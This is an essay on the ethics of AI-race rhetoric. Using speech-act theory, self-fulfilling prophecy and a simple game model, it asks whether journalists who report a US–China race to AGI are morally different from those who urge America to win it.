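# Describing an AI Race and Promoting One: Whether the Moral Difference Holds

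## The claim of a US–China race to AGI and the complaint against those who make it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Many American officials, technology executives and commentators hold that the United States and China are competing to reach it first (the "race claim"). Some of them want the United States to move faster, while others say they are only telling the public what is happening. Critics answer that talk of a race helps start one, or speed up one that might have stayed slow, and that anyone who spreads such talk is partly responsible.

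This dispute is partly about whether the two countries are in fact racing. It is also about whether describing a dangerous rivalry is morally different from urging one side to win it, a question that would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

### Race, arms race, competition

Definitions of AGI vary in how much they require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress used a stricter test, under which, as MeriTalk reported, AGI would have to outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence"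 and suggests wide use across the economy more than a threshold to be crossed. So two people can agree that the countries are racing "to AGI" and have different goals in mind. Rendall and colleagues also mention a few writers who believe that AGI has already arrived, which would mean that reaching it has not led to anyone taking over the world.

A race, unlike ordinary competition, has a finishing line, and being first to reach it matters most. An inventor who files for a patent a week after a rival may get nothing, even if the invention is equally good. In ordinary competition the runner-up can do quite well. Two carmakers may trade places for decades and both make money.

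People who speak of a race to AGI usually think it resembles the patent case. They argue that if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each improvement could speed up the next (an "intelligence explosion"), and a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival can close. Transformer describes how this idea, called "decisive strategic advantage", became popular among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The argument has several uncertain steps, but without something like it the word "race" is hard to justify.

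In an arms race, by contrast, each side arms because the other does, and the race can continue without a finishing line. Britain and Germany, for example, built battleships against each other before 1914 with no end point in view. Scholars of international relations trace this to the security dilemma, in which a state's steps to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds with steps of its own. Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of taking over the world through superintelligence could set off such a dilemma. The United States and China might then be in both kinds of race at once.

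The United States and China might be in a race without being in an arms race, or the reverse. Two laboratories in friendly countries can race for a discovery with no fear on either side, and two frightened governments can build up AI systems for years with no prize for reaching a particular mark first. By itself, evidence that both countries want strong AI industries shows only that they are competing. Calling that competition a "race" requires further evidence, and calling it an "arms race" does too, which is easy to overlook.

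### The claim from 2017 to 2026

The race claim took about a decade to reach its present form. These are the main dates:

- 20 July 2017: Beijing released the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which set the goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.
- 1 March 2021: the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issued its final report, and its chair and vice chair, Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, told Americans that "we must win the AI competition".
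- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the survival of the free world was at stake.
- 19 November 2024: the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the advisory body with the strict definition of AGI, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get there.
- 23 July 2025: the Trump administration published the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, whose introduction puts the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.
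- 13 September 2026: President Donald Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, both invoked China when reporters asked them about slowing AI development down.

Only the two entries from 2024 are directly about AGI or what lies beyond it. The Chinese planners of 2017 wrote of a "first-mover advantage" and called AI a new focus of international competition, but they measured success in research results, industrial output and applications, and they admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in algorithms and high-end chips. The White House had a different goal in 2025. In the opening lines that Asia Times quoted, it tied victory to having "the largest AI ecosystem" and so setting the world's standards. Transformer points out that some of Trump's own advisers have dismissed the idea that AGI is close. A journalist who describes all six entries as part of "the race to AGI"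 is therefore making a judgment about what they have in common.

In September 2026, Trump used the claim of a race to answer calls for a slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (The Business Times, *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*). *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) adds that he thought winning would itself help with the risks.

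Johnson gave two television interviews that Sunday. On NBC he asked for some guardrails but said that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). On CNN he was blunter, saying, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). His whole reason against a moratorium was this forecast about China, which he seems to have expected his audience to accept without further evidence.

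This use of the claim predates the present alarm about AGI. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned in his 2018 Senate testimony that restrictions on American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead.

The 2026 dispute also did not divide neatly into people who believed in the rivalry and people who did not. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* notes that Amodei asked for negotiations with China. He also wanted any slowdown by democracies to go only as far as their lead over China allowed, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Although Amodei had asked everyone to slow down, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to his words on 14 September by complaining about fear-mongering and "vicious competition".

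### The complaint

When the commission under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, reported in 2021, some critics already thought it was feeding a rivalry as well as responding to one. The Nation made the point in its headline, *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*. Grace Werner's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (August 2024) made the case more fully, arguing that the rhetoric and lobbying of American AI companies and their investors "creates a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". Werner observed that the companies address Washington, but Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders believe that falling behind in AI means permanent subjection, they have every reason to catch up or to stop the leader.

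Verity Harding, who directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge University and was the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, made a similar complaint in 2026. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes her as calling the picture of a zero-sum arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism". Harding denies that AI has a finish line, and says leaders who believe in one will conclude that they must never slow down or help anyone else speed up. She would like policymakers to think of the Space Race instead. The Space Race had a finish line too, but she values the diplomacy that turned the rivalry into a set of rules.

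Some of these complaints depend more than others on the race claim being false. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind the Transformer article, calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and a writer could answer him by showing that the race is real. That answer would not help much against Harding's project. Its contributors, as Computer Weekly summarises them, think the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling. If they are right, a writer could do harm even by describing the race accurately.

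They also differ over whom they accuse. Werner accuses executives and investors, many of whom she suspects of wanting money, friendly rules or government contracts. One of her examples is a newspaper article in which Altman writes "we" and seems to mean both himself and the United States. A reporter with nothing to sell is in a very different position. But Werner adds that these people must face the consequences of their framing whatever their motives, and if motives don't matter, the complaint begins to apply to the reporter too. This broader accusation, that those who describe a race are partly responsible for bringing it about, is the authorship charge.

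### The messenger defence

The natural reply to the complaint is that a writer who only reports a race bears no responsibility for it.

The strongest version of the reply begins with citizens' need to know what a rival government is doing. Voters and legislators have to decide on chip exports, military budgets and safety laws, and a rival's actions bear on all of these decisions. In September 2026 some members of Congress were asking for immediate action. A journalist who had good evidence of a Chinese push for AGI and kept quiet for fear of the consequences would be deciding on the public's behalf without telling them. Her silence would also leave the subject to the lobbyists and contractors whom Werner distrusts.

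The defender then argues that silence would achieve little. Governments have intelligence services and do not rely on the press to learn of each other's programmes. China published its 2017 plan, and the White House published its own online. If both governments are racing, they will continue whether or not anyone writes about it, and the people who chose to race are to blame. Warning against a race also requires saying that one exists or threatens, as the critics themselves do.

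Werner grants part of this. She thinks AI companies might reasonably raise the alarm if Beijing were fully committed to developing AI as fast as it could and Washington were lagging. She denied that this was the situation in 2024, when she put China about a year behind. Her objection therefore depends on the facts, and someone with stronger evidence of such a race might satisfy her.

The two halves of the defence are in some tension, however. The first depends on reports changing what people think and do, since otherwise the public would lose nothing by going without them, while the second depends on reports changing very little. A defender can hold both by arguing that voters learn from the article but governments already know what is in it. But voters press governments, and governments watch each other's voters and newspapers, so informing voters may still affect what governments do.

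Real texts are also seldom purely descriptive. Schmidt and Work introduced their findings in 2021 as "an uncomfortable message" about a country unready to compete, as a messenger would. In the same letter they told the country to win, and asked for a new White House council and $40 billion for research. Anyone judging the letter would have to work out which parts the messenger defence could cover.

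### Two writers

Reed and Pryor are hypothetical American journalists with equally large readerships. Each spends months on the same documents and interviews, then publishes a long article concluding that the American and Chinese governments are racing to reach AGI first. The articles have the same evidence, headline and level of alarm, but Pryor adds one sentence, "America must win."

Reed has described a race, because she has said how things are without saying what anyone should do. Pryor has promoted one, which means urging a side to enter, speed up or win, openly or by clear implication. What is the moral difference between describing a race and promoting one, and how large is it?

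It is not clear that Pryor is to blame and Reed is not. Suppose an official in Beijing reads both articles and recommends a larger AI budget. She may well have made up her mind before she reached Pryor's last sentence, and a senator who reads Reed's article may come to the same conclusion as that sentence on his own. Pryor may also have good reasons for what he wrote. If one of two governments is going to have a decisive advantage, it can be reasonable to care which.

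Four things matter in judging the two articles. The first is their performative effects, the changes that a description causes in the thing it describes, such as the larger budget in Beijing. The second is accuracy, since both journalists might be wrong about China, or right about competition and wrong about AGI. The third is tone, since the same evidence could have appeared under a calmer headline and without the word "race". The fourth is the recommendation, which only Pryor makes.

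The example keeps the first three as nearly equal as possible. Any wrong that only Pryor commits must therefore come from his extra sentence, either from what it urges or from what it adds to the article's effects. If Reed has also done something wrong, the fault must lie in the part of the article they share.

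## Reporting, predicting, recommending and endorsing

The documents and interviews behind Pryor's article support everything in it except his last sentence. They might show that two governments are racing, but the claim that America must win also depends on an opinion about what matters. We need to separate reporting, predicting, recommending and endorsing to see what Pryor added and whether Reed could have conveyed the same thing without writing it.

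### Four acts and a test for each

To report is to state, on evidence, that something is or was the case. A statement is a report if readers may fairly ask "How do you know?" and expect the writer to withdraw it if she has no answer. A journalist who writes that a senator believes there is an AI race with China has made a claim about the senator, and her claim is true if he believes this, whatever China is doing.

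To predict is to say what will happen, or probably will. A statement is a prediction if events alone could prove the writer wrong. "China will have AGI by 2030" is wrong if 2030 passes and China has no AGI. Predictions vary in how firmly the writer commits to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes asserting, conjecturing and guessing by how the speaker must answer a doubter. Someone who asserts must be able to say how she knows, someone who conjectures must give some reason, and someone who guesses doesn't have to give any. Most forecasts about AGI are conjectures at best, though they can easily become assertions in a headline.

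To recommend an action is to say that somebody should take it. A quick test for a recommendation is to put "I recommend that" in front of the sentence and see whether the writer's meaning stays the same. Another is to ask whether the sentence would be proved wrong if nobody acted on it. A recommendation would not be, even if the government it was meant for ignored it.

To endorse an outcome, a policy or another person's opinion is to come out in favour of it. A writer has endorsed something if she would have to take back part of what she wrote on deciding that it was bad. A columnist who had welcomed America's lead would have to take back the welcome if she came to think the lead dangerous. A reporter who had written about Chinese chip purchases would have nothing to take back, whether she came to think a Chinese lead harmful or harmless.

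People often recommend and endorse something at the same time, but they can do one without the other. A consultant can tell a government how to win a race she would prefer it not enter. A citizen can hope the United States reaches AGI first and still think nobody should hurry.

Reporting and predicting are both ways of describing. Recommending is broader than promoting a race, because a writer can also recommend a treaty or a slower pace.

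### What a writer says, does and brings about

The grammar of a sentence often doesn't show which act the speaker is performing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat, though the content is the same each time. Similarly, an analyst could say "America will win" as a forecast, a supporter could say it as a boast, and a president could say it to tell his staff what he expects of them.

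The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1911–1960) drew the distinction usually applied to such cases, which has something like canonical status according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012). Austin separated the act of saying something (the "locutionary" act) from what the speaker does in saying it (the "illocutionary" act), such as warning or advising. He separated both from what the speaker brings about by saying it (the "perlocutionary" act), such as frightening or persuading someone. A speaker can urge you to shut the door just by saying "I urge you to shut the door", but can't persuade you just by saying "I persuade you", because persuasion depends on how you respond.

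Reed's words mean that two governments are racing to reach AGI, and she is reporting a race when she writes them. Her report may also inform a voter, alarm a senator and help an official in Beijing get a larger budget.

The messenger defence is that Reed only reported, while the authorship charge concerns the effects of her article. Both can be true of one article. Pointing out that Reed recommended nothing does not answer a critic who complains about the budget in Beijing. But showing that her report had the same effects a recommendation would have had does not make it a recommendation. Much of the quarrel over race talk seems to come from each side answering a charge the other did not make.

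### Which side has to give way

*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) describes a man who shops for groceries from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical. Anscombe wanted to know what kind of mistake there is when a list and the shopping do not match. Suppose the basket contains margarine. If the detective's list has butter on it, he has to correct the list, but if the husband's list has butter on it, he has to change what is in the basket.

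Philosophers now call this difference "direction of fit", as Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998). A description, like the detective's list, should match the world, while a recommendation, like the husband's, is meant to make the world match it. If the Chinese government turns out to have no AGI programme, Reed has to correct her article. But if the United States loses, Pryor has nothing to correct in "America must win" and will say that the country failed to do what it had to do.

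Statements about the future are harder to sort, because a forecast and an intention can use the same words. Anscombe first uses "prediction" broadly, to include orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future. She then separates intentions from estimates by the justification, if any, that the speaker gives. Someone who says "I'm going to miss the train" will justify it by pointing to the clock, while someone who says "I'm going to take the early train" will tell you what he wants to do when he arrives. Similarly, an official who says "We will be first" is making a forecast if she justifies it with figures about chips and engineers, but announcing an intention if her reason is that a Chinese victory would be intolerable.

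Direction of fit is easy to confuse with cause and effect. Suppose the detective guesses what the man will buy and writes it down, and the man, having lost his own list, finds the detective's and shops from it. The detective's list has now caused the purchases it predicted, but it is still a forecast, because if the man had bought something else, the detective, not the man, would have been wrong. A forecast of a race could help cause the race in the same way and still be a description.

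### The premise that readers supply

In Book III, Part I of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that writers on morality move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining how. Philosophers usually conclude that no "ought" follows from "is" alone. Some have looked for exceptions, but none of these would let you infer a duty of the American Congress from the size of a Chinese computing cluster without a premise about what matters.

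Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show where that premise goes. They oppose the view that a powerful country, usually the United States, should race, and they set out four assumptions behind it:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
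- Some other country is racing, or is likely to.

None of these assumptions contains the word "should". Concluding that the United States should race requires a further assumption, that governments should do what serves the national interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that concluding that racing is morally right requires a more demanding one, at least if everyone's interests count, which is that an American victory would be much better for the world. Reed's article supports the fourth assumption. Readers who finish it wanting a bigger American programme have supplied much of the rest of the argument themselves.

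A person can accept the assumptions used to justify an AI race without endorsing one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum initially grant all four assumptions but still argue that a race has much larger downsides than its supporters admit, including a higher risk of nuclear war and of losing control of AI systems. They are unsure whether a country should race even if it were certain that its opponent was racing, and they say that human extinction may be far worse than an adversary's dominance.

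With this in mind, consider the sentence "China will get there first unless we build faster." It has no "should" in it either. The argument that makes it sound like advice runs as follows:

1. China will reach AGI first unless the United States builds faster.
2. China must not reach AGI first.
3. So the United States must build faster.

Most American readers will assume line 2 without noticing, but a reader in Shanghai may accept line 1 and be pleased by it. Line 3 also follows only if line 2 is a very strong claim. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be bad but a careless race would be worse accepts only a weaker version of line 2 and can reject line 3.

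The word "unless" matters too, because it rules out every other way of keeping China from getting there first, such as an agreement under which both countries slow down. It also leaves open whether building faster would work. A critic might therefore do better to argue that line 1 is false than to complain that it is disguised advice.

### How a factual sentence can advise

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, offered an account of how people mean more than they say. He called the additional meaning an "implicature". In one of his examples, a man asks where he can get petrol, and a woman answers, "There's a garage around the corner." She has not said that the garage is open or sells petrol. But her answer would be useless otherwise, and she seems to be trying to help, so he takes her to mean that he can get petrol there. Blome-Tillmann works through this example in detail in *Conversational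 Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*.

Grice thought that hearers could reason in this way because people normally cooperate in conversation. They try to give as much information as the conversation needs. They avoid saying what they believe to be false or have no evidence for, they stick to the point, and they try to be clear. When someone's words, taken literally, seem to break one of these rules, the hearer looks for something else the speaker could have meant.

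Suppose a newspaper asks a columnist whether Congress should pause AI development, and he replies only, "China will get there first unless we build faster." This does not literally answer the question, but his readers assume he is trying to answer it, and they know that he, like most of them, does not want China to be first. He knows they will infer that he opposes a pause, and he does nothing to prevent it, so he has advised Congress against one. Speaker Johnson relied on the same unstated premise when he rejected a moratorium, but he stated his conclusion.

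If the question had been "Who will reach AGI first?", the columnist's sentence would have been a complete answer and not advice. So we cannot tell from the wording alone whether a factual sentence recommends a race. We also need to know what question the writer was answering, and for whom. Grice admitted that he had stated his rules as if people talked only to exchange information, and that the scheme should also cover "influencing or directing the actions of others". That description surely fits an opinion page, though it fits a news page much less clearly.

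Grice's theory has a weakness that should make critics of Reed careful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* explains, the reasoning that yields real implicatures yields imaginary ones just as easily. People who say "Some athletes smoke" commonly mean that not all of them do. By the same steps, one could "prove" that they mean it is false that several do, which hardly anyone means. Similarly, different readers of Reed's article might infer that she wants the United States to speed up, to negotiate, or to sabotage Chinese data centres. Each of these would give her article a point, but she may have meant none of them.

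Even if a reader can extract a recommendation from a text, the writer has made it only if she intended readers to find it and they can tell that she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who asks a smoker whether he intends to quit. She may well hope that he will, and he may guess that she does, but she has not suggested it by asking. Similarly, Reed may hope that America wins, and her readers may suspect that she does, but that doesn't mean she has urged anyone to do anything.

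### The cancellation test

Grice also gave a test for whether a speaker has said something or only implied it. Blome-Tillmann quotes him as saying that a speaker can explicitly cancel an implicature by adding "but not" followed by the implied claim, or "I do not mean to imply that". A speaker can say "There's a garage around the corner, but it's closed at this time of day" without contradiction, whereas "John is a bachelor, but he is married" is contradictory because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

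To test whether a claim about an AI race states a recommendation, we can add "and I do not say we should" and see whether it still makes sense. "China will get there first unless we build faster, and I do not say we should" makes sense, since someone who fears an accident more than China could say it. "We must win, and I do not say we should" contradicts itself. Pryor's "We must win" therefore states a recommendation, whereas the sentence about China at most implies one.

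A writer whose sentence passes the test may still have recommended a race, because the test shows only that he could have used the sentence without giving advice. The columnist who answered the question about Congress added no disclaimer, and he advised against a pause just as surely as the woman in the street directed a driver to petrol. If he knew readers would take his answer as advice, it counts against him that he could have prevented this with a few words. A disclaimer can also be insincere, for instance when it follows three thousand words written to frighten people into action.

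People hold each other to what they imply, though not quite as strictly as to what they say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers that she has to work. If she does have to work but is going to the party anyway, she has not lied to him, though she may have misled him. Similarly, a writer who implies a recommendation can truthfully say that he never stated it, but that does not answer the complaint that he implied it.

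### Eight sentences

The table's entries range from a bare quotation to an open call to win the race. The last column shows the result of adding "and I do not say we should" to each one.

| Sentence | What the writer or speaker does | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Official X said the US is in a race." | Reports a statement | Natural |
| 2. "The US and China are racing to reach AGI." | Reports a race | Natural |
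| 3. "China will probably reach AGI first." | Predicts | Natural |
| 4. "China will get there first unless we build faster." | Predicts, and may also recommend | Makes sense, and withdraws any advice |
| 5. "If the US wants to be first, it should build more power stations." | Recommends a means without endorsing the goal | Makes sense if it means "should want to be first" |
| 6. "The greatest risk of AI is that China wins." | Endorses a view of which outcome is worst | Surprising but consistent |
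| 7. "We will be first," said by a president | Announces an intention, and may give an order | Very odd, but not a contradiction |
| 8. "We must win." | Recommends and endorses | Contradiction |

Sentence 1 commits the journalist only to the claim that X said it. If she had written that X "recognised" that the US is in a race, she would also have vouched for the race, because people can only recognise what is true. Bias in the choice of whom to quote is harder to detect. A reporter who quotes six officials who want to speed up, and nobody who doubts that there is a race, may have taken a side even if each sentence, like sentence 1, only reports what someone said. The cancellation test won't detect this because it applies to one sentence at a time.

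An engineer with no opinion about China could write sentence 5, because it is conditional advice that leaves the choice of goal to someone else. But if Congress has already voted to make being first the national goal, the condition is met, and she has told Congress what to do.

Sentence 6 shortens a line that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote from the venture capital firm a16z: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Calling one risk the greatest requires comparing how bad different outcomes would be as well as how likely they are, and counting chips can't settle that comparison. The sentence is therefore not purely factual, although it looks like a factual statement about risk. It also doesn't recommend that the United States race. Someone could agree with it and still oppose a race because China would probably win.

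The force of sentence 7 depends on who says it. An analyst who said "We will be first" would be making a forecast, as in sentence 3. Austin stressed that some acts, such as naming a ship or appointing a treasurer, require authority. When a president says "We will be first", he may be telling his agencies what to work towards, and he gives other governments a reason to believe that America is trying. If racing is partly a matter of trying to get there first, his announcement is evidence for the race claim. A president who says only "We are in a race" therefore has a weaker claim than Reed to be just describing, since whether the country races is partly up to him.

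One official sentence can combine several of these acts. In its AI plan, the White House calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", a line that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote. The sentence assumes that a race exists and endorses winning it. It also announces a policy, because it comes from the government that would have to win the race.

### "Predicted, not endorsed"

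Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on the distinction themselves. In a survey of people who favour racing, they mention *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and remark that in it a race between the United States and China is "predicted, not endorsed". They do not want readers to count Kokotajlo as a supporter of a race merely because he expects one.

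In their next sentence they turn to Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which they also call a prediction but quote as capturing the essence of the view that the United States should race. So they do not think a text is neutral just because it makes predictions, and they give no rule for telling the two cases apart.

In the four-sentence passage that the two philosophers quote, Aschenbrenner forecasts that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, reports that China is still in the game, forecasts that the survival of the free world will be at stake, and asks, "Can we maintain our preeminence over the authoritarian powers?" He never uses the word "should". He could have added "and I do not say we should maintain it" at the end without contradicting himself, but readers would have wondered why he was neutral about the survival of the free world.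 His question seems to work like "Can you pass the salt?", which is usually a request rather than a question about ability. I think most readers would agree that the two philosophers were right to treat the passage as advocacy, because its forecasts serve as grounds for an action that Aschenbrenner plainly wants.

### Whether any description is free of values

Some philosophers would say this whole exercise is mistaken because no description is purely factual. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that fact and value are entangled. His best-known example is the word "cruel". Calling a teacher cruel both describes how he behaves and condemns him for it, and Putnam denied that one could remove the condemnation and keep a neutral description that picks out the same behavior. Writing about AI and China is full of terms that both describe and judge, such as "authoritarian", "threat" and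 "free world". A journalist's values also affect which facts she thinks are worth months of work and how sure she wants to be before she publishes.

All of this seems right, so Reed cannot claim to have written from no point of view. But it does not follow that she has done the same thing as Pryor. Nobody can name the minute when a cup of tea goes cold, but tea left overnight is cold and freshly poured tea is hot. Sentences 1 and 8 differ just as clearly, even if reasonable people still disagree about sentence 4. Putnam himself objected to treating facts and values as wholly separate, but accepted that a more modest distinction can be useful.

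Entanglement also blurs some of the lines between the four acts more than others. A value-laden word usually shows what the writer approves or disapproves of, so it blurs the line between describing and endorsing much more than the line between describing a race and recommending one. Someone who calls the Chinese government authoritarian has condemned it, but she has not said that America should build AGI faster. She might think that a frightened authoritarian government is the worst kind to race against. Similarly, Reed's decision to publish shows that she thinks the public ought to know about the race, a view that a peace campaigner would share.

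Putnam's point is a stronger objection to a writer who says "I only gave the facts" as though that settled the matter. If he has called one side the free world and the other a threat, he has supplied part of the missing premise along with the facts, and readers can reasonably ask him to defend it.

Reed could make her position plainer by ending her article with "I do not say that America should win." That sentence would be consistent with everything else she wrote and would rule out one reading of her article, though it would probably not change the budget in Beijing.

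## How a description can bring about the rivalry it describes

An article about a race can help cause one only if someone reads it, comes to believe something new and behaves differently as a result. That behaviour then has to bring the two countries closer to racing, and any of these steps can fail.

### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" and, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), explains it with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is flourishing and could quickly turn much of what it owns into cash. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Worried depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the queues worry others, who join them. No bank can repay everybody at once, so within two days the rumour has made the bank insolvent.

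Merton contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't change when astronomers predict its return. He also gives an example much closer to the AI race. Two governments believe that war between them is "inevitable", so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own. Their stockpiles grow, and eventually the expectation of war helps cause a war.

Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to behaviour that makes it true. The bank in his example was solvent and would have lasted for years without the rumour. If the United States and China were already racing when Reed published, her article was not a self-fulfilling prophecy in this sense, even if it sped them up. Werner and Harding both use the phrase, and if they mean what Merton meant, they imply that the race claim was false at first.

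Merton also saw that the maker of such a prophecy will "cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right". If the two countries are plainly racing in 2030, that alone won't show whether the people who announced a race in 2024 foresaw it or helped to cause it.

The sociologist Michael Biggs thinks Merton's requirement that the belief be false is too strict. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) describes police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no fact about whether the crowd was "really" violent beforehand. But if it would have gone home had the police held back, the police created the violence they expected. Biggs therefore includes "arbitrary" beliefs as well as false ones. A belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. A government that hasn't yet decided how fast to pursue AGI is a little like the crowd,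 so Biggs's account suits governments better than the bank example does.

Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is causing what. Depositors think they are reacting to a weak bank when they are weakening it. British drivers know that they keep left only because everyone else does. Two governments that knew they were racing only because each expected the other to race would be more like the drivers, and they could at least negotiate.

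Biggs also tests supposed examples of self-fulfilling prophecies by asking whether changing the belief would have changed the outcome. Merton's main example was white Americans who denied black children a decent education because they thought them less intelligent. Biggs suspects that this belief was largely an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have led to better schools. We can ask the same about AI. If American companies would have built AGI as fast as they could for the money, with Washington's help, then fear of China is their justification and not the cause. A critic who says that executives talk about China only to win contracts still has to show that somebody else believed them and acted differently as a result.

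### Using an idea, being changed by it, and making it true

A phrase can become popular in government without changing what the government does. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the influence of financial theories on markets, made a distinction that is useful here. MacKenzie, in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), argues that such theories can work like engines that change the economy, when we might expect them to be cameras that record it. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, quotes the four terms that MacKenzie uses:

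- "Generic performativity" means that people in the economy, or those who regulate it, use a theory.
- "Effective performativity" means that their use of it has some effect on the economy.
- "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that their use of it makes the economy more like the theory's description.
- "Counterperformativity" means that their use of it makes the economy less like the description.

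MacKenzie's main example is the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give someone the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. (This Merton is the economist Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son.) Traders adopted the formula in the 1970s. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it to profit from gaps between prices, not because it discovered price patterns that already existed. The paper adds that this kind of influence has limits.

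Suppose a Pentagon official copies the phrase "race to AGI" from Reed's article into a presentation. He has used her idea, and if the presentation wins money for an office that protects government computers, the idea has also had an effect, but the two countries are no closer to racing. The world becomes more like her description only if somebody puts more effort into reaching AGI first. If her article alarms both governments so much that they open talks, the world becomes less like her description. Critics who show that officials have adopted the word "race" have shown that the idea is used, but not that it has had an effect or brought the countries closer to racing.

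The boundary between using an idea and being changed by it isn't always sharp. Ortmann (2026) points out in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* that traders are part of the market, so when they adopt a new model the market has already changed a little. Similarly, if an article leads officials to adopt the goal of being first, they have already begun to race. Ortmann would keep a separate category for effects that bear on whether the original statement is true. This category includes remote effects and ones the speaker never intended, so Reed can't exclude the budget in Beijing by saying that she didn't want it.

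Two of Mäki's points help defend people who describe a race. An economic theory changes the economy only if people learn it, believe it and act on it, and a journalist likewise doesn't start a race just by saying there is one. Mäki also observes that a theory can be true even if people made it true by using it. So showing that race talk helped cause a race does not show that later reports of the race are inaccurate.

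### Fear of the rival

The most familiar way for a description to cause a rivalry is by changing what each government believes about the other. A computing cluster that helps a country defend its networks can also help it attack someone else's, so a rival that can't tell which purpose it serves has reason to build one too. The political scientist John Herz named this kind of problem the security dilemma in 1950.

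Werner thinks this has already begun. After the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. She argues that each side sees the other's moves as confirming its fears. However, China was responding to export controls, not to essays about a race. If talk of a race played a part, it did so by making the controls easier to adopt or making them look more threatening in Beijing.

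We can use a simple game to see when a report about a rival could start such a cycle. Suppose each of two governments has to choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race to AGI or to show restraint. These invented numbers show how good each outcome would be for the government that is choosing:

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

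Both governments like mutual restraint best. Racing alone brings a lead but is expensive and risky. The worst result for either is to hold back while the other races.

The right choice depends on what the rival will probably do. Let *p* be the chance that the rival races, as the government sees it. The average payoff from each choice is then:

- Racing: 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*
- Restraint: 0*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 4*p*

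Racing is better when 3 − *p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, which happens when *p* is above 1/3.

Suppose American officials at first put the chance that China will race at 0.25. Restraint is worth 3.00 and racing 2.75, so they hold back. Then they read Reed's article and others like it, and their estimate rises to 0.40. Restraint is now worth 2.40 and racing 2.60, so they race, even though they still think China will probably hold back.

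They race anyway because wrongly holding back is worse for them than wrongly racing. If they race against a rival who would have held back, they get 3 instead of 4, but if they hold back against a rival who races, they get 0 instead of 2. Biggs explains bank runs in much the same way. A depositor who withdraws from a sound bank loses very little, while one who trusts a failing bank may lose everything, and waiting for better information makes that larger loss more likely.

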